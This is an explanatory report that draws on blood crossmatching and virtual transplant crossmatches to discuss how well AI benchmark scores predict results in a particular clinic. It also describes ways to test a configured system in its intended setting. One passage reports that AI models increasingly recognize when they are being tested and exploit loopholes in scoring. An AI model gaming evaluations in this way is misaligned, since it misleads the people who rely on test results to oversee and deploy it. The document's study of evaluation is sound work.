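Some patients don't clearly belong in either group, those who need only a records check or those who need a full crossmatch. Mazepa and colleagues describe a 55-year-old woman who was due to have her gallbladder removed and whose screen was positive for anti-M, an antibody that rarely does harm. Because hers did not react at body temperature, the doctors allowed an electronic crossmatch, and she received one unit without any sign of hemolysis. Reactions that fit no known antibody are harder to judge. Mazepa and colleagues cite a study of patients with such reactions, in which 15% of repeat samples contained a clinically significant antibody.

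The laboratory needs a current sample as well as a record of the patient's blood group, because the record may be correct but belong to another patient. If the laboratory has no valid sample in an emergency, ANZSBT requires it to issue group O red cells and forbids it to select cells using an old blood group.

### Wrong blood in the tube

The same problem can affect the sample. "Wrong blood in tube" means that someone drew blood from the wrong patient, or labeled the right patient's blood with another patient's details. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 samples comes from a study of nearly 700,000 samples in ten countries. According to Notify Library's *Sample Errors*, the researchers looked for samples whose blood group differed from an earlier result for the same patient, and found similar rates in nearly all the countries.

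Suppose a nurse draws blood from a group A patient and labels the tube with the name of a group O patient in the next bed. The computer compares the group A result with a group A unit and approves the unit. The unit would also pass a serological crossmatch, because the plasma in the tube has no anti-A. The group O patient, who does have anti-A, then receives group A blood.

Comparing a sample's blood group with an earlier result on file, or with a second sample if the patient is new, can reveal that the tube holds someone else's blood. FDA prefers two separately drawn samples and advises against testing the same one twice, because this mistake, known as wrong blood in tube, is the main cause of ABO errors. ANZSBT accepts either a new sample or a second portion of the original. Testing a second portion can reveal a laboratory mistake but not a mislabelled sample, because both portions come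 from the same sample.

UK reports show that the second sample catches many errors. In 2022, hospitals with a two-sample policy reported 826 cases of wrong blood in tube that staff discovered before any harm was done. Staff found 317 of these (38%) through the policy (SHOT, *Near Miss*, 2024). In 110 cases, the second sample was the wrong one. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and colleagues, 2025) counts 899 cases for 2024. Of the 448 with blood group details, 184 (41%) could have led to an ABO-incompatible transfusion. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they do not show how many go unnoticed.

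Two samples help only if staff take them independently. Rosa and colleagues describe an emergency department where a doctor identified a patient by bed number instead of by name, and drew both the first and the confirmatory sample from the wrong person with a single needle insertion. Both samples were AB-positive, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The laboratory rejected them because its records listed the intended patient as O-negative with red cell antibodies. If the patient had been new, the laboratory would have had no such record to check against. SHOT's guide recommends software that prevents the same person from collecting both samples at the same time.

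Few ABO errors reach a patient, but those that do can cause severe harm. Between 2016 and 2025, UK hospitals reported 37 ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions and 2,949 near misses that could have led to an ABO-incompatible transfusion (SHOT, 2026). ISBT's *Moments that matter* reports two deaths and four cases of major harm among 21 such transfusions in 2017–2022. Most of the 21 involved a failure to identify the patient.

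Many of these errors happen outside the laboratory. AABB's *SHOT Report* (2026) lists five ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions in the UK in 2025, all due to clinical errors, and points to weaknesses in how staff collect blood and give it to patients. A crossmatch cannot stop someone from giving a correctly matched unit to the wrong patient. In the same year, anti-Wra, which standard screens miss, caused only one reported reaction. For most patients, checking identity is therefore likely to prevent more harm than bringing back the antiglobulin crossmatch.

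### The crossmatch in kidney transplantation

In kidney transplantation, the crossmatch once made a far larger difference. In 1969, Patel and Terasaki compared the results of the test with what happened to the transplanted kidneys. Mahowald (2021), in *The CDC crossmatch in the era of flow cytometric cross-match*, gives their figures:

| Crossmatch result | Transplants | Immediate failures |
|---|---|---|
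| Positive | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Negative | 195 | 8 (4%) |

Patel and Terasaki did not assign patients to the two groups at random, but a twentyfold difference is hard to attribute to other differences between the groups. They wrote that people could reasonably question the ethics of transplanting a kidney without knowing the crossmatch result, and the test became routine.

The antigens that matter most here, apart from ABO, are human leukocyte antigens (HLA), proteins on the surface of nearly all cells that have a nucleus. Tissue typing identifies the donor's and recipient's HLA, which shows how many of the donor's antigens are foreign to the recipient but not whether the recipient already has antibodies to them. Two patients with the same tissue type have the same mismatches with a donor, but if only one has made antibodies to that donor's HLA after a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier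 transplant, the donor's kidney may fail at once in that patient alone.

The crossmatch tests for those antibodies directly. *Development of the Crossmatch Test in Kidney Transplantation* (Katalinić, Crnić Marčetić and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. A technician mixes the recipient's serum with white blood cells from the donor and adds rabbit serum. The rabbit serum contains complement, a group of proteins that can destroy cells coated with antibody. A dye then enters the damaged cells, and the technician uses a microscope to estimate how many have died.

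The test missed some dangerous antibodies. According to Katalinić and colleagues, about 15% of sensitized recipients (those who already had HLA antibodies) lost the kidney early despite a negative result. A more sensitive version, the flow cytometry crossmatch, followed in 1983. It replaces complement with a fluorescent reagent that attaches to the recipient's antibodies on the donor's cells, and a laser instrument measures the glow.

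Patel and Terasaki's result is consistent with the McMaster study, in which the red cell crossmatch prevented no detectable harm. The McMaster patients had already passed a good antibody screen. Laboratories in 1969 had no comparably precise way to list a patient's HLA antibodies, so the crossmatch gave them information that the tissue type could not.

### From donor cells to a virtual crossmatch

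That changed in the early 2000s with single-antigen beads, tiny plastic beads that each carry one kind of HLA protein. A laboratory can test a patient's serum against up to 100 kinds at once and record which kinds the antibodies bind. Meanwhile, DNA methods let laboratories type donors in much greater detail.

In a virtual crossmatch, the laboratory compares a list of the patient's HLA antibodies with the donor's HLA type. The result is positive if an antibody on the list matches one of the donor's antigens. A virtual crossmatch is a fuller prediction than a blood bank's electronic crossmatch, which compares only the main blood groups and relies on the patient having no other significant antibodies.

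A virtual crossmatch takes an hour or less, compared with about three hours for a flow crossmatch and five for the original test (Rocha, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2023, *Crossmatch assays in transplantation*). The shorter time matters because a kidney from a deceased donor deteriorates while stored on ice.

In 2014, Ontario stopped requiring a physical crossmatch before most deceased-donor kidney transplants. A large Toronto program routinely ran a flow crossmatch the day after each operation until June 2018. Khalili, Famure and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Elimination and Rationalization of Cell-based Assays in Deceased Donor Kidney Transplant*, followed the program's next 358 transplants, up to March 2021. Of these, 246 (69%) had no flow crossmatch before or after the operation, 105 had one before, and seven had one after.

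The program still tested patients whose antibody profile was less certain. A patient needed a flow crossmatch before surgery if any of the following applied:

- The laboratory had tested six or fewer serum samples.
- The patient had gone through a sensitizing event, such as a transfusion, since the last sample.
- The patient's antibodies ruled out at least 80% of donors.
- Some of the antibody results were unclear, or the patient had antibodies to a group of HLA antigens called DP.

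The program ran this test for 139 patients and canceled three transplants because of a positive result, an incremental yield of about 2% in a group it had selected for higher risk. The program could not check whether those three kidneys would have failed.

Within three months of surgery, ten of the 358 patients had antibody-mediated rejection, in which the recipient's antibodies attack the kidney (9.63 cases per 1,000 person-months). In the three years before the change, there were five cases among 353 transplants (4.82 per 1,000 person-months). Khalili and colleagues conclude that the new policy is safe because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). That conclusion is too strong, because the rate doubled and, with only 15 cases in total, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

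Other details make it less likely that the missing tests caused the extra cases. The program used to run the dropped test after the operation, when the result could affect drug treatment but not the choice of kidney. Rejection was also no more common among patients without a flow crossmatch (6 of 246, or 2.4%) than among those with one (4 of 112, or 3.6%), though the untested patients were at lower risk to begin with.

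Two other series support the same conclusion. Rocha and colleagues cite a ten-year study by Taylor and colleagues in which 27% of patients with a physical crossmatch had acute rejection within a year, compared with 25% of those without. At a San Francisco hospital, 215 patients received kidneys without a physical crossmatch, and more than half of them had antibodies that ruled out at least 99% of donors. None had an immediate, antibody-driven rejection.

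### The case for keeping the physical test

The virtual crossmatch can miss antibodies to rare HLA variants that the beads do not carry, just as red cell screening missed anti-Mur in Suining. It can also miss antibodies the patient has made since the last sample. The beads can produce false positives too, because their proteins may differ in shape from those on living cells. Mahowald argues that a flow crossmatch is still useful when the bead results are ambiguous, for example when an antibody seems to react only with a damaged form of the protein. Katalinić and colleagues add that many laboratories keep the physical test for highly sensitized patients, whose antibodies are harder to list accurately.

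The physical test also gives false positives. At Katalinić and colleagues' laboratory in Rijeka, Croatia, about 2% of comparisons had a positive physical crossmatch and a negative virtual one. Most of these positives came from non-HLA antibodies, which many specialists regard as harmless.

The Toronto results are some reason to be cautious about that view. Twelve patients received a kidney despite a positive flow crossmatch because the bead test found no HLA antibodies to the donor. Two of the twelve had antibody-mediated rejection, compared with one of the 93 patients whose flow crossmatch before surgery was negative. Three cases are weak evidence, but the flow crossmatch may have detected something harmful that the bead test could not. Khalili and colleagues did not test the patients with rejection for non-HLA antibodies.

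### When a prediction can replace the test

In both fields, laboratories dropped the direct test once they understood how the harm arises and could describe the donor and recipient well enough. The harm arises when an antibody in the recipient binds to an antigen from the donor, so a laboratory that knows the relevant antibodies and antigens can predict the result without mixing samples. It doesn't need to know about antigens to which the recipient has no antibodies. If the description is incomplete or inconsistent, for example because there are too few serum samples or the blood group results conflict, the laboratory goes back to testing the actual cells.

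Laboratories also had to show that the prediction worked. British transplant guidance, which Khalili and colleagues quote, allows a center to stop running physical crossmatches after surgery if an audit of enough cases shows that they agree with the virtual ones. If a clinic wanted to skip a deployment test because an AI system had a good benchmark profile, it would need similar evidence that such profiles predict results in clinics like its own.

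## How well do benchmark scores predict results in a particular setting?

A model that leads on one benchmark usually does well on others, so general benchmark scores are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. They are much worse at predicting how often a model will succeed at one clinic's work, especially when patients or staff decide what to type into it.

### The case for a general score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that, of two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on the first benchmark also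 scores higher on the second about 77% of the time.

Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores from models tested on several of the benchmarks show which ones are harder, and a model that does well on the harder ones gets a higher index score. This lets people compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish between newer models.

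Principal component analysis tests how well one number can summarize many scores. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If that sum, called the first component, captures nearly all of the variation, the benchmarks rank models nearly the same way.

The newest analysis of this kind, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), strongly supports the general score. It used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot contained 96 model configurations, each a single model at one level of reasoning effort, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation.

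Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. Zhu held out each of these in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, so someone who knew only a model's average score could have made a good guess at its standing on a work-related benchmark. The eleven still included the other three work-related benchmarks, and Zhu notes that holding out all four at once would have been a stricter test.

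Other analyses give lower figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected results for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They found a figure of 54.8% when they grouped 30 benchmarks into five kinds of work, and a much lower one when they compared the benchmarks individually. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses factor analysis, a related method, and reports 75%.

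| Analysis | Data | Variation captured by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by kind of work | 55 models, 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 54.8% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
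| Krsteski and colleagues, by benchmark | 162 to 169 models, 9 to 28 agent benchmarks | 25.0% to 33.5% |

Some of this spread comes from missing data, because most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues filled each gap with an average value, which makes benchmarks look less related than they are, while Zhu used only configurations with complete scores. The two highest figures are not independent, because both use data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The number of factors varies between studies, as does the size of the first one. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the differences partly to the changing population of AI systems.

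Epoch AI's second component was small and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the component's name, "Claudiness". Epoch AI uses it to ask why one dimension dominates. One possibility is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. The other is that models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

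The difference matters to a clinic whose work is unusual. If one ability determines performance on every task, a model with high scores should also handle the clinic's obscure record software. If developers train each skill separately, the correlation reflects what they chose to train and may not extend to software they didn't consider. Epoch AI considers its evidence for this second view weak. A benchmark of tasks absent from the training data would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what that data contained.

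### From a ranking to a success rate

Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a medical exam, and their drafts at a clinic are acceptable 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The two sets of figures are perfectly correlated, so the exam scores identify the best model for this clinic, but nurses would still have to rewrite four in ten of its drafts. Principal component analysis cannot reveal this problem, because it subtracts each benchmark's average score before comparing the models.

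The way a benchmark is scored can greatly change models' success rates while leaving their ranking almost the same. HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark in the *Messier* collection, sets 1,000 tasks and checks each answer against between 23 and 194 requirements. When Krsteski and colleagues ran five models from 2024 and 2025 on it, the answers met 29% of the requirements on average, but only 0.17% of attempts met every one. The choice of scoring rule hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.975, though with only five models). A law firm that wants a rough draft and one that wants a finished document could therefore use the same ranking, but the success rates relevant to them would be very different.

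*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level. Naam used Epoch AI's index to estimate this length for models that OpenAI and Google use internally, and compared it with the companies' own data on real work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies and METR define tasks and success differently. But even if those differences explained half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the benchmark estimate would still be about six times the companies' figures.

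Correlations also look stronger than they are among models released around the same time, which are the ones most buyers compare. Epoch AI points out that two models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, so a wide range of release dates raises the correlation. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for this drop included zero.

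A clinic buying a system today will probably compare a few recent models with similar scores. Across Zhu's 96 configurations, an average score explained 77% of the variation on a held-out benchmark. If the clinic's models differ in average score only a third as much as those configurations did, the explained variation shrinks to a ninth of its size. If the unexplained variation stays the same, the average score then explains only about 27% of the differences between the clinic's models.

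Blood compatibility is an extreme case of this unexplained part, because no donor unit is best for every patient. An AI system's result in a clinic depends on the model's general ability, the difficulty of the clinic's work, and how well the model fits that clinic. If fit hardly matters, the same model is best everywhere, and one local trial would show later buyers in that clinic roughly what to expect. If fit matters a great deal, each pairing of model and clinic has to be tested separately.

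The 20.6% of the variation that Zhu's first component doesn't explain is a mixture of fit and chance. This suggests that fit accounts for a modest part of the differences between models, at least on these twelve benchmarks. But all twelve are public tests that developers can train for, while a clinic's messages are not public and were not written to test models. Zhu also warns that the analysis doesn't establish whether these scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

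The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this problem an evaluation gap, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that the gap has become harder to close because models now more often recognize that they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the scoring. A high score may then reflect behavior that will not continue after release.

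### Near-perfect averages

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can still produce surprising results on easy tasks. It has 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and within each family the task stays the same while names, layout or order change.

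Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual measure, the share of single tries that succeed. They also calculated a stricter one, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on the usual measure and averaged 85.8% on the stricter one.

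Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 96.9% of the time would get through 16 tries without error only 60% of the time if its mistakes were random. The real figure is higher because a model often fails the same question repeatedly. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only some of the time.

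The errors that repeat are the ones a clinic might find by testing a system on the clinic's own messages. They also depend on details that people would overlook. In one set of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused few errors. A quality check had found all four equally clear, so people had little reason to expect this. In general, a user's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to what a model will find easy, as people and models tended to find different types of question hard (a rank correlation of −0.64).

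Small differences in average score can also become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the strict measure. The larger difference would matter more for a workflow that needs many correct steps in a row.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions to make models fail. At least one of a group of earlier models had already failed each question, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability in daily use. It is also not clearly worse than human performance. Four people who each tried one question from every family were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and they did not have to answer all four versions four times. Because Humanity's First Exam is itself a benchmark, its results partly support the case for better benchmarks. A clinic that cares about consistency could ask for a strict score of this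 kind before running its own tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how often the company's coding agents finish tasks without human help in its research staff's actual work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, in which an agent watches a new model's training for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The rate was 46% for all tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

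A research group that relied on the 46% would expect far too little of an agent in one job and far too much in the other. The figures are company estimates. Employees chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the gap may reflect harder assignments in one area. A manager deciding where to use the agents would still face that gap, because the harder assignments are the ones that need doing. The figures also go out of date quickly. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October, so a group relying on a local test from spring would have badly underrated the agents by fall.

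### Members of the public and medical advice

The evidence so far concerns models that receive a complete question and answer it alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an ordinary person describes the problem to the model.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people and gave them written scenarios, ten in all, describing medical problems someone might face at home. Each participant had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

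The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions, but most of that knowledge did not appear in the users' final answers.

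The conversations help to explain why. Models tested alone received the full scenario, while participants chose which symptoms to mention and often left out important ones. Models also suggested several possible conditions, some of them wrong, and participants did not always pick the right one. Neither problem can arise with an exam question, because it includes all the relevant facts and no one has to choose among the model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues report that tests with patients simulated by another language model did not predict the human results either.

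The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. But the study is a randomized comparison with a large effect, and a higher exam score could not have fixed the problem it measured, because the models alone were already close to the maximum on naming conditions.

The same model can be nearly always right with some users and usually unhelpful with others, so a hospital could not apply the result directly to a tool for its doctors. Because doctors know which symptoms matter, the model might lose much less of its accuracy when they use it.

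### Can a test of the model alone be enough?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn observations of this kind into a general argument. Alignment here means, roughly, that a system behaves as its users and operators intend. They write a system's behavior in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, tools and user interface) and C is the rest of the deployment context. A benchmark tests M while it holds S fixed and leaves C out. Since B depends on all three, they argue, evidence about M alone cannot settle what B will be.

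The paper's example is a model that helps clinicians with decisions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows its first answer. Another makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks whether two drugs interact, the first system answers at once and the second asks for the missing facts. Both hospitals use the same model, so testing the model alone could not distinguish the two systems.

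This argument is logically sound, but it shows only that a model's scores do not determine how a system will behave. Predictions can be good without being certain, as the electronic crossmatch shows. Someone who knew the model's scores and knew that the second hospital requires questions about allergies would expect the second system to ask about them. The argument rules out prediction from M alone, but not from M together with a good description of S and C.

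Whether such a prediction works depends on how M, S and C combine. If an instruction to ask about allergies had the same effect on every model, a hospital could test the instruction once and keep it when switching models. Vishwarupe and colleagues found evidence against such a uniform effect when they combined three leading models with four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts. In one set, they told the model to help users check its answers, for example by pointing out assumptions and doubts. Trained coders, who did not know which instructions a model had received, then rated the transcripts.

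With these instructions, one model's score reached the top of the scale, while another's did not change. No one could have predicted this from separate scores for the models and the instructions, because the effect depended on the combination, just as the reaction between anti-Jka and a Jka-positive cell depends on both the antibody and the cell.

The experiment was small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination if they were evenly divided. It measured how helpful the answers looked to coders, not whether real users caught more mistakes. The results support testing the configured system instead of the bare model. This testing could be done in a laboratory with the hospital's own instructions, before any clinician or patient is involved. The evidence that C also matters comes mainly from studies with users, such as the one by Bean and colleagues.

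Vishwarupe and colleagues also checked what 16 existing benchmarks measure. None scored whether a model helps users verify its answers. Of the first 11 they examined, only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. Four of the benchmarks tested some kind of interaction, but mostly different kinds. Developers could fill some of these gaps with new benchmarks, but no general benchmark could include a particular hospital's staff or its rules about who approves a prescription.

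### Matching a profile to a setting

If a single score gives too little information to predict results in a particular setting, a more detailed description might give enough. Transplant laboratories used such descriptions when they replaced many physical crossmatches with virtual ones. Two methods from AI research provide some of this detail.

The simpler one is documentation. Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *BenchmarkCards*, propose a standard record for each benchmark that states its purpose, data sources, scoring method and known limitations. A clinic that reads the card for a medical benchmark might learn that all the questions are in English and come from US licensing exams. It would then know that the score doesn't measure how well a system handles messages in its patients' second language or dates written day first. In the researchers' studies, benchmark creators and users found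 that the cards made it easier to choose a suitable benchmark.

Such records are needed. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The blood bank's equivalent of a benchmark card is the sheet that comes with a set of screening cells and lists the antigens on each one. A laboratory can learn from the sheet that its panel lacks Mur, but not whether a patient has anti-Mur. Similarly, a benchmark card can show that nobody has tested a model on day-first dates, but the clinic must know that its date format matters and look for it. A card also depends on the people who fill it in. In Suining, one manufacturer's list did not mention Mur.

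ADeLe goes further and makes predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe how it works:

1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of what each level means. The scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, knowledge of different fields, and features such as how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and 5 or more means a very high demand.
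2. The model under study answers thousands of rated questions. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time.
3. A statistical program learns how the ratings of a question relate to that model's success or failure. It can then estimate the chance of success on a new question from the ratings alone.

Suppose most of a clinic's messages need level 2 medical knowledge, but some need level 4 reasoning about several drugs at once. A model with ability 5 in medical knowledge and 3 in reasoning should handle the first group well and often fail on the second, a difference that a single average score would not show.

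The researchers tested the method on 15 language models, using 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, it correctly predicted success or failure about 88% of the time. It did better than predictors that learn from the wording of the questions, particularly on tasks and benchmarks absent from their training data. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks had misleading labels. For example, one based on a civil service exam was supposed to test logical reasoning but also required specialist knowledge.

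Whether 88% accuracy is good depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model gets 80% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be correct 80% of the time without looking at the questions. In 500 messages, a 12% error rate would mean about 60 wrong predictions, and the clinic would not know which ones. The predictions are most useful for showing which kinds of message are risky, so that staff can check those more closely or keep them away from the system.

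ADeLe has also been used to predict answers to benchmark questions, but a clinic's result depends on retrieving the right record, on what the patient leaves out and on whether a tired nurse notices a mistake. None of the 18 scales measures these. General ability scales are also poor at catching narrow faults. If a model with excellent reasoning misreads 04/05 as April 5, ADeLe would still predict success, because the message containing the date would be rated as easy.

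In one respect, ADeLe is more like an antibody screen than ordinary benchmarks are. A clinic could have last year's messages rated for the abilities they require before it looked at any AI system, much as a laboratory screens a patient before choosing a donor. It could then rule out models that lack those abilities, without a trial run.

A blood screening panel can be short because decades of reports show which antigens matter. Nobody has a comparable list of the features of clinics, law firms or schools that turn a harmless trait of an AI model into a fault, and ADeLe's scales describe only what makes questions hard in general. Such a list would have to come from failures in actual use, and users would need to audit its predictions at their own sites, as transplant centers did with the virtual crossmatch.

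## How is an AI system tested in its intended setting before release?

Without a list of the local features that cause trouble, an organization has to look for them itself, which it can do in six steps. It describes the setting, specifies the exact system to be tested, tests it on local cases, runs it where its output has no effect, lets real users try it, and releases it in stages. The early steps put no patient or customer at risk, while the later ones cost more and can reveal problems that depend on people.

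One example, invented along with its numbers, illustrates all six. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year wants a language model to draft its discharge summaries. A discharge summary tells the patient's family doctor what happened in the hospital, which drugs the patient should now take and which test results are still pending. A hospital doctor will check and sign every draft.

### Describing the setting

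Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a method for turning vague concerns about a system into things that someone can measure. The evaluators start by collecting inputs:

- the people who will use the system, answer for it or feel its effects
- the system's purpose and likely uses
- limits on time and staff, and the unwritten norms of the workplace
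- policies, logs and other documents
- the laws and standards that apply

They then interview staff or hold workshops, group the answers under named properties such as "over-reliance", and work out how the system's behavior could lead to each outcome. The main output is a Context Brief, which records the people involved, the points where someone makes a decision, the open questions and the evidence that would answer them.

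Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical rail company that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. In its brief, the company notes that its hiring staff are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The ranking may therefore determine who gets an interview, even though staff can override it. To find out whether it does, the company needs to know how often staff override the ranking and whether they read an application before or after the AI's summary of it, neither of which it can learn by testing the model alone.

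For the invented hospital, part of the brief might look like this:

| Concern | What to measure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drug list right? | Share of drafts that match a pharmacist's list | Past records |
| Do doctors save time? | Minutes from opening a draft to signing it | Doctors at work |
| Do tired doctors sign without reading? | Share of planted errors that they correct | Practice sessions |
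| Can patients follow their copy? | Whether they can name their drugs and next appointment | Patients |

The interviews also reveal details that no policy contains. The heart ward writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, while the neurology ward uses it for multiple sclerosis. Drugs that the hospital has stopped stay on the patient's drug list, marked only by an end date in a separate column. Nurses sometimes record Spanish-speaking patients' own words, including "constipado", which means having a cold.

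The brief should also say who bears the consequences of a failure. If a summary lists a blood thinner that the hospital stopped because of bleeding, the family doctor may renew it and the patient may bleed again. The hospital would probably hold the doctor who signed the summary responsible, although somebody else chose the system. The hospital, however, benefits if the system saves ten minutes per summary.

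This step mainly takes staff time. A language model can search the documents for likely problems, but Holmes and colleagues write that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually means talking to the staff. They also acknowledge that many organizations lack the skills for such interviews and often have outdated documents. The method is still a proposal, since the rail company is fictional. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise recommends interviewing experts about how the work is actually done. She also suggests collecting the queries people type during a pilot.

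### Confirming that it is the same system

A good score is useful to the hospital only if it comes from the system the hospital will run. A version of Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick scored well on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In April 2025, it became public that this was not the version Meta had released for download. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

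Meta had partly disclosed this. Its announcement, which Willison also quoted, credited the score to an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the leaderboard didn't expressly forbid customized entries, but that readers were not told the result did not apply to the free model. The Decoder (2025) reports that the customized version consistently wrote longer answers than the standard one, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o when LMArena tested it, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

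*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Some companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. Selecting the best score inflates the result even when no variant is better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good models varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

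The same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Developers of open-weight models publish them as files, and many companies then sell access to copies on their own computers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports how one such model, gpt-oss-120b, scored on a mathematics exam when run by different companies. The median score was 93.3% at six or more providers, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of models. Microsoft traced its low score to old software that ignored the requested level of reasoning effort and always used "medium". Five days after Willison's first report, Azure's score had risen to 93.3%.

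Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the choice of provider as the largest source of variation in scores. The model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a set of science questions at the best providers and below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and others refused requests because of traffic limits. Epoch AI counted all of these as wrong answers, which exaggerates the differences in answer quality, but missing drafts would also be a problem for a hospital.

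The software around the model also affects its performance. Epoch AI found that replacing this scaffold on a coding benchmark changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a common program for serving models. The model had made 1,286 requests to outside tools without a formatting error on the developer's own service, but these requests were broken on vLLM's default setup. In the hospital, a fault like that could stop the model from fetching a patient's laboratory results.

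Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offers a set of checks for such faults. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the first check is whether the provider applies the right settings, and the others run only if it does. They include reading text in images, calling tools and solving long mathematics problems, which can expose memory faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. A hospital would not normally run the checks itself, but it could ask its provider for the results.

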